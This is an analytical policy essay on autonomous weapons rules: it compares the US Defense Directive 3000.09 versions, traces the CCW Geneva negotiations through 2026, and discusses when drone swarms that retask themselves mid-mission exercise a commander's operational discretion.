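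The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps much of the same wording. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported. That is fair overall, but the revision changed the rules on area and on lost contact.

Under both versions, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but software may still find, track and rank those targets, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to them. The earlier example of forty launchers and twelve munitions was hard to classify under the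 Geneva wording but is easier to classify here. An operator has selected all forty launchers, so the weapon is probably semi-autonomous even though the software decides which twelve to hit.

The 2023 version also defines "specific target group", which the 2012 version left undefined, as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a particular model of tank. The Geneva Chair recorded much the same interpretation three years later. If a commander sends twelve drones against "air-defence vehicles", the drones are an autonomous weapon under this definition, however small the kill box.

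Whether a weapon is labeled autonomous or semi-autonomous mainly determines who has to approve it. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary procurement, and so do some autonomous ones, such as supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version of the policy extended this exemption to supervised systems that defend drones.

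Under US policy, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior approval. Officials therefore have to review a drone group that can hunt by category, even if commanders mostly give it lists of named launchers. Under the Geneva wording, by contrast, the same twelve drones could be a LAWS one day but not the next, depending on how they are used.

The officials approve a weapon's design and the way it will be used, not individual missions. They must review the weapon again if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, target sets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. If they had approved a drone group for hunting launchers, adding military lorries to its targets could well require a new review.

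### Time, area and the duty to stop

The 2012 version of the directive limited only time. Weapons had to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they could not, they had to end the engagement or seek an operator's input before continuing. The 2023 version added a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A cap on strikes is presumably an operational constraint, although the directive does not mention one.

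Suppose one of the twelve drones has two minutes left in its time window when it finds a launcher four minutes away. The drone has to break off or request more time from an operator, and if the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only break off. The same applies if the launcher leaves the box before the drone strikes, and probably also if the drone loses track of its position.

These limits depend on what the commander and operator intend. The directive sets no maximum area, duration or number of strikes, so a commander who intends to cover a whole province for a week can comply with it. It also does not define "engagement". If an engagement begins when a drone picks a target, the rule does not limit how long the drone may search beforehand.

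The revision also lowered how certain officials need to be. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons behave as required, but since 2023 these measures only have to provide "sufficient confidence". The new standard is more realistic, because no test programme can cover every battlefield. The department also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the directive alone does not settle whether a commander may send drones on a mission like the invented one, with its 42 per cent chance of a false match.

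The directive's broadest requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive allows weapons that need no human decision about each strike, so a commander may be able to exercise all the required judgment before launch.

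### The missing lost-link rule

The 2012 version had an explicit lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and vehicles. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage individual targets or specific target groups that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone group with a list of six launchers could not start looking for a seventh because an enemy had jammed its radio.

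The 2023 version omits this sentence, though the deletion probably changed less than it might seem. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to engage only targets an operator has selected, with or without a radio link. A weapon designed to choose new targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and needs senior approval. The old rule was arguably not an absolute ban, because senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside it.

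Still, the current version of the directive contains no plain instruction on what a drone should do when it loses contact. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing, so designers and testers have to take them into account. But the directive does not prohibit an approved autonomous group from selecting and attacking targets after losing contact, if the group can keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

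The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The current waiver clause drops a 2012 exception that kept the legal review from being waived, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. The waiver does not cover the requirement to keep engagements within the intended time and area, so that requirement applies even to a weapon that skipped the senior review.

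### The overdue revision

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, so the public may not see all the new rules in any case.

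Trump gave little direction on limits. The update is supposed to make the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and keep it under the chain of command, but it must also fit a wider policy of removing barriers to rapid use. That policy calls for AI that is controllable, meaning people can monitor its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It is hard to see how a drone group without a communications link could meet this definition in flight, but the words "as needed" leave the Pentagon some room for interpretation.

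Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) want the update to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that assigns targets to many drones at once. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), they argue that the important decisions increasingly come from this software, while officials still picture the drone or the munition. They also urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, so they don't aim to slow it down. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

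The present definition may already be broad enough to cover a drone group's planning software, because it depends on what a weapon system can do, regardless of which part does it. But that software could run on an unarmed server and come from a different company than the drones. Mentioning it explicitly would make it harder to argue that officials need to review only the drones.

Congress may also act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could not abolish it by issuing a new directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require weapons to:

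- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end their operation
- have fail-safes that permit manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The ten drones near Bakhmut would have failed the first requirement because nobody could watch them or call off an attack. The last requirement would give investigators some of the evidence that is now hard to get after a mistaken strike. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. But the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It gave new duties to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

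The Pentagon is setting up a headquarters for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command is due to reach its first operating stage by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists cover its commander, robotics careers and purchasing powers, but not the revised directive.

### The measures in the Geneva draft

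The December 2025 draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS is more specific than the American directive about which limits a weapon should have:

| Subject | US directive, 2023 | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | No general restriction, but senior reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Restrict the types, and use LAWS only against "military objects" |
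| Area | As the commander and operator intend | Restrict the area, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter |
| Time | As the commander and operator intend | Restrict the duration |
| Number of strikes | No explicit limit | Restrict the number of engagements that the weapon can carry out autonomously |
| Stopping | End the engagement or obtain operator input if the weapon cannot keep to its limits | Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation |
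| Changes during a mission | No explicit rule | Do not let the system significantly modify mission parameters without human intervention |

The Geneva list covers all four of the approved limits: the target set, area, time window and maximum number of strikes. Like the directive, it gives no figures, but it links the limits to whether the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. A commander who sends drones across a province for a week may intend the mission's full duration and area, which satisfies the American wording. But the commander could hardly foresee what the drones would find on the sixth day, so the Geneva test would be much harder to meet.

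The measure on stopping allows either a weapon that people can deactivate in time or one that disables itself, so a drone group could comply without a communications link. A timer that made each drone harmless after two hours would probably be enough. It would protect people after the deadline, but nobody could use it to cancel a strike before then.

"Military objects" is also an unusual phrase. The law of war uses "military objective", which can include a civilian building that enemy soldiers are using. The draft could mean the same thing, or it could limit LAWS to attacking objects such as tanks and radars. It might also rule out attacks on people, but that is uncertain because the draft describes LAWS as including weapons that cause injury.

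The draft's rules differ in force. It prohibits the use of LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. But states only "should" take the measures on targets, area, time, number and mission parameters to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A state could reject one of these measures and argue that it had achieved the same result another way. No part of the draft was final until the Group had agreed on all of it.

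### What changed by September

The report the Group adopted on 4 September 2026 was still a set of elements for a possible instrument and created no new legal obligations. But governments had changed some of the wording. Part of the evidence for this is a statement Turkey made hours before adoption, which the United Nations preserved in an automatic transcript.

Turkey listed several paragraphs that used "must", including one on legal reviews of new weapons. The December draft said that states "should" conduct such reviews, so the wording seems to have become stronger. Turkey took the new wording to reflect only duties that each state already had. Its list did not include paragraph 36, which seems to contain the measure on mission parameters. That measure may still have been a "should", although Turkey made clear that its list was incomplete.

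Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the September report "heavily watered-down". He writes a newsletter on disarmament diplomacy and is openly critical of both countries. Turkey's statement confirms that a measure on mission parameters remained in some form, but does not mention the limits on area, duration and number of engagements.

Turkey joined the consensus with a reservation about that measure. In its view, paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being", including navigation and self-protection. This is a reasonable reading of the December wording, which restricted significant changes to the parameters, not what a weapon does within them. Few people would object to autonomous navigation, but self-protection is more serious if it includes firing at threats to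 the drone. The reservation also makes the original authorisation very important, because the broader the parameters are, the more retasking a group can do without changing them.

Turkey added that references to control and human judgement do not create new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase. It also opposed using the Group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

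The United States has long objected to "human control" as a standard and prefers "human judgment", the term in its own directive. The December draft required both. A person can have one without the other. An operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but exercises little judgement. A commander may exercise judgement by studying a valley and choosing a narrow target category, then lose control when contact with the drones is lost. The first example supports the American claim that control is not enough. The second doesn't show that judgement is enough, because the commander chose the category before anyone knew which vehicles the drones would find.

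### The Review Conference

The Group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding protocol and had called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. In October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans.

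The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed negotiations on a protocol early in the week, but by Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. They then discussed an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to become a protocol, but later dropped that presumption.

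At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Much of this happened in private, so parts of this account rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

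The conference mandated the Group to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

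Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that governments serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the consensus rule. A group that elaborates an instrument can still produce the text of a protocol, and Russia or the United States could have blocked the result even if the group had a mandate to negotiate. A treaty outside the convention could avoid the veto, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

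## When does changing the mission in flight become operational discretion?

In its December 2025 draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS wanted states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human involvement. But a drone group can change much of a mission without modifying any parameter, and some changes that look small on a map take the group outside what its commander approved. This makes it hard to tell when the group begins to exercise operational discretion, which means making choices about targets and force that normally belong to a commander.

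### Who makes the change

The US Air Force tried two very different kinds of retasking within about three months. Its Golden Horde programme gave small guided bombs radios and shared planning software. In February 2021, four of these bombs detected a "pop-up" target in flight and divided several targets among themselves under preset rules, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In May, a ground station sent six bombs a message directing them to a new high-priority target (AFRL, 2021).

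If a person orders the change over a link, that person exercises the discretion. This is ordinary dynamic targeting with an unusual weapon, and the new target needs the same checks as any other unplanned target. An operator who can redirect a drone with two clicks may still have no authority to add a target. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister, states in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) that only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress.

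If a drone group changes its own mission in flight, nobody reviews the new plan before the strike. The software applies criteria that people wrote before launch, when they knew less about what the drones would find.

Designers can also have the drone group propose a change for a person to accept or reject, as when commanders rejected the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial. This arrangement depends on a communications link, so somebody still has to decide what the group may do alone if the link fails.

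### What the designers of CODE and Golden Horde planned

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, faced that decision in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). In DARPA's (2015) plan, the aircraft would recommend actions to a mission supervisor, who would approve them, reject them or tell the team to collect more data. This would let one person command six or more aircraft. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, the supervisor would also "direct any mission changes".

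In 2018, up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones took part in three weeks of trials against simulated air defences at Yuma, Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that a human commander set the objectives and supervised at first. When radio contact and satellite navigation were denied, the aircraft searched for and engaged both planned and pop-up targets, and "retained mission plan intent" without live human direction. After another demonstration in February 2019, DARPA (2019) explained that a drone that lost contact used to fall back on its last programmed mission, whereas a CODE team could respond to different targets as they appeared.

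With this design, an enemy can change who makes the decisions by jamming the link. While the link works, a supervisor can approve or reject the changes the drone team proposes. Once it fails, the team makes similar changes alone, even though no commander has assessed the battle and judged it a good time to hand over that authority.

The commander may have accepted that before launch, but how much depends on what "intent" meant in the software, which DARPA did not explain. If a pop-up target had to belong to a type the commander had approved, the team was only finding examples of that type, but if the target merely had to serve the objective, the team was deciding what was worth attacking.

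CODE aircraft were also meant to recruit CODE-equipped drones from nearby friendly forces to make up for losses or meet unexpected threats (DARPA, 2016). Recruiting need not change any target, but it takes drones that the neighbouring unit's commander had set aside for something else, and deciding which forces go where is a large part of a commander's job. The Defence Ethics Committee would allow such recruiting provided that no system can give another a mission outside the initial framework without validation from the chain of command.

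Golden Horde's designers borrowed the idea of a playbook from American football. In AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2022), a "play" is a group behaviour that the weapons switch on or off when predefined conditions arise, and each mission has a playbook of acceptable plays. The weapons were to attack only targets or specific target groups that a human had selected during planning. Preset rules also covered what the weapons should do if they found no acceptable option.

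The first test, in December 2020, showed the value of a fallback location. Two bombs detected a satellite-navigation jammer, but their rules gave other targets higher priority, so they selected the top two. AFRL reports that incorrectly loaded weapon software kept the new commands from reaching the navigation system, and the bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

AFRL has given two different reasons for calling these weapons semi-autonomous. The 2022 fact sheet's reason is that a human selected the targets, which is also the test in the American directive. The reason AFRL gave after the first flight was that the bombs follow preset rules and an approved list of plays. But a weapon could follow every rule and use only approved plays while attacking something that no human had selected. The pop-up target in the February 2021 test fits the directive's definition only if a planner had already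 selected it, perhaps as a transmitter that might switch on during the flight. AFRL did not report whether a planner had done so.

### Six changes to one mission

The invented mission from earlier can show which changes matter. Twelve drones, each carrying one weapon, again have a 40 km² box, 45 minutes and a cap of eight strikes. This time analysts have identified eight air-defence vehicles. The commander approves either those eight vehicles or the whole category "air-defence vehicle". The link fails soon after launch, so the group makes every change itself.

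| Change | If the commander approved the eight vehicles | If the commander approved the category |
|---|---|---|
| A drone takes over a lost drone's target | Within the limits | Within the limits |
| The order of strikes changes | Within the limits | Within the limits |
| A ninth vehicle of the same type appears | Outside, because it is a new target | Within, if the group has a strike left |
| The drones find a command post | Outside | Outside, unless the description covers it |
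| One of the eight vehicles drives 2 km past the boundary | Outside the area | Outside the area |
| The group switches to blocking a road | Outside, unless it hits only listed vehicles | Outside, unless it hits only air-defence vehicles |

Taking over a lost drone's target is the most routine of these changes, but it can make the strike count uncertain. If a drone goes silent during its final dive, the others may be unable to detect whether it hit anything. The cautious rule is to count that weapon as used, which leaves seven strikes for what may still be eight vehicles. Under a less cautious rule, the group could make nine strikes.

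The group can change the sequence of its attacks without breaking a limit, because the commander never set a sequence. For example, it might attack the southern vehicles first because of cloud over the north of the box. This could still ruin the plan if friendly aircraft are due to cross the north in ten minutes. A commander who cares about the sequence therefore has to include it in the limits.

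The ninth vehicle comes out of a wood and matches the description perfectly. Whether it is a new target depends on the form of approval. It is new if the commander approved a list of eight particular vehicles, but if the commander approved a category, it was part of the target set before anyone knew it existed. The vehicle, the drones' software and the chance of hitting a tractor by mistake are the same in both cases.

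The newcomer might also be one of the eight that has moved, and the drones would need recent positions or continuous tracking to tell.

The command post might be worth more than any of the launchers because it directs all eight, so attacking it would take a commander's judgement. Staff would want to know who else is in the building and whether their own intelligence officers would rather listen to its radio traffic than lose it. If someone wrote the target category broadly enough to include command vehicles, the group could strike without a commander weighing these questions and still be within its written limits.

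When one of the eight vehicles leaves the box, it still has an approved target but is outside the approved area. There may be friendly troops 2 km beyond the boundary who don't know that drones are hunting nearby. Planners can allow for the target's movement in advance. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, searched an area based on how far the enemy ship could have sailed since launch. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes it in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

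On land, letting the drones follow a vehicle up to 2 km beyond any edge of a square 40 km² box expands the area where they may strike to about 103 km². A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers those 2 km in three minutes. In 45 minutes it could travel 30 km, and letting the drones follow it that far would expand the area to about 3,600 km².

Blocking a road is a different mission from attacking critical targets. It is a form of terrain denial, which a monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) treats as a separate mission for autonomous weapons. To keep the road closed, the group has to threaten or hit whatever drives along it, so its targets depend on the traffic.

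The approved limits set what the group may attack, where, when and how many times, but not what the attacks are for. If two of the listed vehicles are on a narrow bridge, destroying them closes the road without breaking any limit. If the approved target is a category as broad as "military vehicle", the group could spend the whole mission blocking the road and still stay within its limits.

A human order over the link would not necessarily make the switch acceptable either. The Defence Ethics Committee accepts that the command may modify a mission, but wants a regulated technical and operational process before a system moves to a new field of employment. Drones tested against launchers may be poor at telling a fuel convoy from a line of refugees' cars.

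### Choosing which listed targets to attack

Ranking targets on a fixed list does not count as selecting them under American policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes the 2012 definitions, which allow software to handle "prioritizing selected targets".

That makes sense when the group can hit everything. The CBU-105, a weapon Work describes, released 40 small submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each could find a vehicle to attack. The whole process took seconds. Work argues that having 40 operators approve or abort each attack would be prohibitive, and it is hard to see what they would have contributed.

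It makes less sense when weapons run short. Suppose only five of the twelve drones survive to attack, and four of the eight vehicles guard the route that friendly aircraft will use that night. Of the 56 ways to choose five targets from the eight, only four include all four guards, so a group that chose at random would clear the route in one mission out of 14. In the earlier example of forty launchers and twelve weapons, there are about 5.6 billion possible selections. The commander approved every launcher in each of them, but did not choose between destroying a whole air-defence network and thinning out the defences everywhere.

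Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, found a related gap in the American definition. "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked the Future of Life Institute. If selecting a target means picking it from among those available, software that chooses five of eight vehicles is selecting targets, even though a human approved all eight.

Choosing priorities can therefore be discretion if the choice affects whether the mission succeeds and no human has ranked the list. Ranking the targets in advance is a fairly easy remedy. In Golden Horde, a mission planner loaded the rules that put other targets above the jammer, so the bombs applied a human ranking. The commander has much less say in the final ranking when it comes from a score that also depends on camera angle and light, as in the example based on the Swedish trial.

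### Discretion at any new target

Roff also makes the strongest case for drawing the line at the target list. In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), she argues that creating target lists is "inherently strategic" and that handing this ability to a machine undermines existing command. Her argument is about creating whole lists, but it extends naturally to a drone group that adds targets to an existing list. The Defence Ethics Committee's rule that only the chain of command may change targets mid-mission supports the same limit.

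A rule against striking new targets is easy to state, and an investigator can check compliance by comparing the strikes with the list. But it treats striking a ninth launcher, identical to eight that the commander wanted destroyed, as seriously as striking an unlisted command post. It also doesn't cover chasing a listed vehicle into an area full of friendly troops, because that target isn't new. And if the commander approved a category, it isn't clear what "new" means, because no human had seen any of the individual vehicles.

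### Discretion at approval by category

Drawing the line at categories avoids that problem, since the machine then has discretion from launch. According to the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War's *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* (2025), a set of slides, a user who activates a weapon with a generalised target profile no longer chooses the specific target or the precise timing or location. The slides present this as part of a definition, not as a theory of command, but these are nearly the same choices that make up operational discretion.

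Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) go further in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, where they treat discretion as a duty and conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also object to such weapons, even if the weapons come to follow the rules on conducting hostilities better than people do. The law of war generally permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire out of compassion, for political reasons or on a whim, so wars do less harm than the law allows. That restraint is lost when a machine attacks every lawful target it identifies, as if the law required it.

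Shany and Shereshevsky object that nobody is left to decide whether to spare a launcher. This is a strong objection, but it does not show that the machine has taken over the commander's role. A group that must strike every launcher it finds has less discretion than a pilot, because it cannot decide to spare one. The software starts to choose only when it finds more launchers than the group has weapons, or when its designers let it weigh one target against another.

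*Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* also accepts that its argument does not necessarily justify an absolute ban, and that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh it. Even a constrained human choice might meet its concern about dignity, so it might be enough for a commander to be able only to accept or reject the drone group's proposals.

Work rejects the idea that approval by category leaves too little to human judgement. In his view, people have exercised appropriate judgement if the weapon's choice of target is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. He acknowledges that weapons that select their own targets are more likely to hit the wrong thing. But his test would be easy to pass, because almost any launch begins with a deliberate decision. It works better for telling the twelve drones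 from a malfunctioning weapon than for telling a narrow approval from a wide one.

### Discretion at the power to change the limits

The French approach allows a machine to make many choices, as long as it cannot rewrite its own instructions. The Defence Ethics Committee defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems programmed to be able to change their rules of operation, and it wants France to renounce them. It would permit "partially autonomous" weapons, which can identify and engage targets within a framework that the command sets for each mission. The framework covers the target, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. If an urgent situation calls for a new framework, the chain of command must explicitly approve it.

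With a list of eight vehicles, the group could reassign a lost drone's target or change the order of strikes without asking permission. It would need permission for the ninth vehicle, the command post, the pursuit across the boundary and the roadblock. This division matches ordinary military practice quite well. Engineers can use it to decide what to lock, and a simple monitor can enforce the limits on position, time and number.

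Its weakness is that a group with very wide limits never needs to change them. An officer could approve "military vehicles" across a province for a week, and the drones could do almost anything there without changing their framework. The French government's own version is narrower still. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), a working paper for the Geneva talks, reserves the term "fully" autonomous for systems that act without any human supervision or dependence on a chain of command. France (2024) described them as acting "without any form of human subordination". An analysis in War on the Rocks stresses how narrow the committee's definition is and notes that fully autonomous systems in this sense did not yet exist.

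Exceptions written in advance cause another difficulty. The committee notes that people write all of a system's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". If a commander lets the drones follow a listed vehicle for up to 2 km outside the box, the drones have not changed a limit, because the box was effectively larger from the start. But if the rule lets them cross the boundary whenever the target is important enough, they would be making the commander's decision, even though they would still be following instructions.

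The Geneva draft leaves similar room for interpretation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that some participants were concerned about the word "significantly" in the rule on modified parameters. Two kilometres is almost a third of the width of the box in the example, and a commander and a manufacturer could easily disagree about whether that is significant.

### Discretion as a matter of degree

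*Warbot Ethics*, an essay in the military strategy journal The Strategy Bridge, describes how commanders give subordinates more or less autonomy depending on the mission, the subordinate's capabilities, the assessed risks, the area and how many non-combatants are present. It proposes variable settings for armed robots too. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes a similar range of authority, from searching a defined area for the enemy to destroying targets there. The harshest setting is for battles where no civilians are present.

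The history of one American weapon fits this view. After the 1991 Gulf War, engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles (113 kilometres), search a kill box of 62 square miles (160 km²) and destroy any target that matched its library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it. They thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the area or duration of the search grew. A data link would have helped, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack. The leaders were weighing risk, not discretion, but no particular number of square miles made the weapon unacceptable to them.

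Area and time are imperfect measures of discretion, though. The number of remaining decisions that depend on the mission's purpose seems to matter more. A ranked list of eight vehicles leaves very few such decisions. An unranked list of forty vehicles with only twelve weapons leaves many, and an instruction to "keep the air defences quiet tonight" leaves nearly all of them, even in a tiny kill box.

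A rule that depended on degree alone would be difficult to enforce, since nobody could say at which point an officer had broken it. *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, by the disarmament group Article 36, lists limits on target types, duration, area and scale as core elements of effective rules, along with preventing changes in systems without meaningful human control. This combination is more convincing than either part alone, because the limits determine how much discretion the drone group has at launch and the bar on changes stops it from acquiring more.

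### The comparison with human subordinates

Commanders have never approved every shot. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, describes three standing orders that already set how freely soldiers may fire. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" lets them engage targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" lets them engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The essay argues that the controlling judgement is the commander's choice of order, not the decision to fire in each engagement. A drone group restricted to a list of eight launchers has less freedom than a soldier under "weapons tight", who could fire at a ninth after identifying it as hostile, without calling anyone.

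Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, calls soldiers themselves autonomous weapon systems. Training cannot prepare them for every situation, so armies rely on their judgement. The American doctrine of mission command depends on that judgement, because commanders state their intent and leave subordinates to work out how to achieve it.

A pilot who finds a command post inside an open kill box and decides to attack it is exercising a great deal of discretion, with the commander's approval. The comparison with drones therefore shows only that delegating discretion can be acceptable, not that the drones lack it. Whether it is acceptable for drones depends on whether the reasons for trusting a pilot also apply to software.

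Corn thinks the reasons for trusting soldiers with discretion mostly don't apply to machines. Armies trust soldiers because officers train them, discipline them and build a culture around them, even after basic training. Commanders cannot shape a machine's reasoning in this way. Corn compares the machine to a replacement soldier who goes into combat straight from initial training, but adds that even this recruit would start to absorb the unit's culture on arrival. US Army War College Press' *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* states that mission command presupposes high proficiency and a common ethos among everyone who makes decisions, from squad leaders to senior officers.

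A human subordinate can use that shared background to interpret an order that no longer fits. If the launchers have already withdrawn, a pilot may realise that the commander no longer needs the road closed. Software can act on this only if somebody anticipated the withdrawal. QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, strongly favours autonomous formations and likens commanding them to delegating to trusted subordinates. But it calls for commanders to specify permitted and prohibited actions far more explicitly, including what the machines should do in conditions nobody foresaw. It would leave people to decide whether a strike serves political objectives.

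Corn wants developers to show, before armed forces buy one of these weapons, that it will comply with the law at least as well as the best-trained soldier. He does not conclude that states should ban these weapons. His requirement would move most of the control from the battlefield to procurement, along with some of the discretion, because an engineer or planner who scores a command post 9 and a launcher 7 has made part of the commander's choice, perhaps years earlier.

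Human judgement is a modest standard for some tasks, including identifying targets. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors. This is a good argument for letting software help to identify vehicles. It is much less relevant to whether software should decide that a command post matters more than a launcher, because that is a judgement about the purpose of the attack.

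Command responsibility is hard to apply to drones, and Corn adds that a field commander has little influence over how a machine reasons. But people under stress often cannot reconstruct why they acted, and DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that machines can leave better evidence by recording the information they considered and the options they rejected. An investigator could see that the command post outscored the next option by two points and ask who set the scores. However, a single-use drone destroys its records when it hits the target, and a group that has lost its link cannot transmit them first.

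## Why do armed forces widen the limits in wartime?

A commander who finds the approved limits too tight can loosen them before the next launch without necessarily breaking any rule, because neither the law of war nor American policy sets a maximum area or duration. Several wartime pressures encourage this. Their effect on drone groups must mostly be inferred, since armed forces rarely publish the orders that set such limits. There is better evidence about earlier wars in which forces treated presence in an area as grounds for attack, and about recent ones in which people reportedly rushed target checks.

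### Jamming

If the lost-link rule tells drones to hold fire, the enemy can protect its launchers with a jammer. The invented mission, in which twelve drones hunt six launchers, gives an idea of the cost. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 70 per cent of missions, and a supervisor with a working link rejects every false match. The averages per mission are then:

| Box | Lost-link rule | Launchers destroyed | Wrong vehicles hit |
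|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Hold fire | 1.8 | 0 |
| Quiet | Continue the attack | About 6 | 0.4 |
| Crowded | Hold fire | 1.8 | 0 |
| Crowded | Continue the attack | 3.9 | 3.5 |

In the quiet box, continuing the attack more than triples the number of launchers destroyed, and the drones hit about two wrong vehicles in every five missions. Many commanders would probably accept that. In the crowded box, the drones hit almost as many wrong vehicles as launchers. A force might adopt the rule in open country and then keep it when the fighting reaches a town.

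Jamming also gives commanders a reason to approve wider limits before launch. Nobody can add a newly discovered launcher to a target list once the drones are out of contact, so a commander may approve a target category instead. Nobody can extend the time window either, so the commander may start with a longer one.

The drones in Zaporizhzhia and near Bakhmut reportedly attacked without a link to an operator. Both cases fit this explanation, but neither shows a commander trying a stricter rule and then relaxing it.

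### Targets that move before approval arrives

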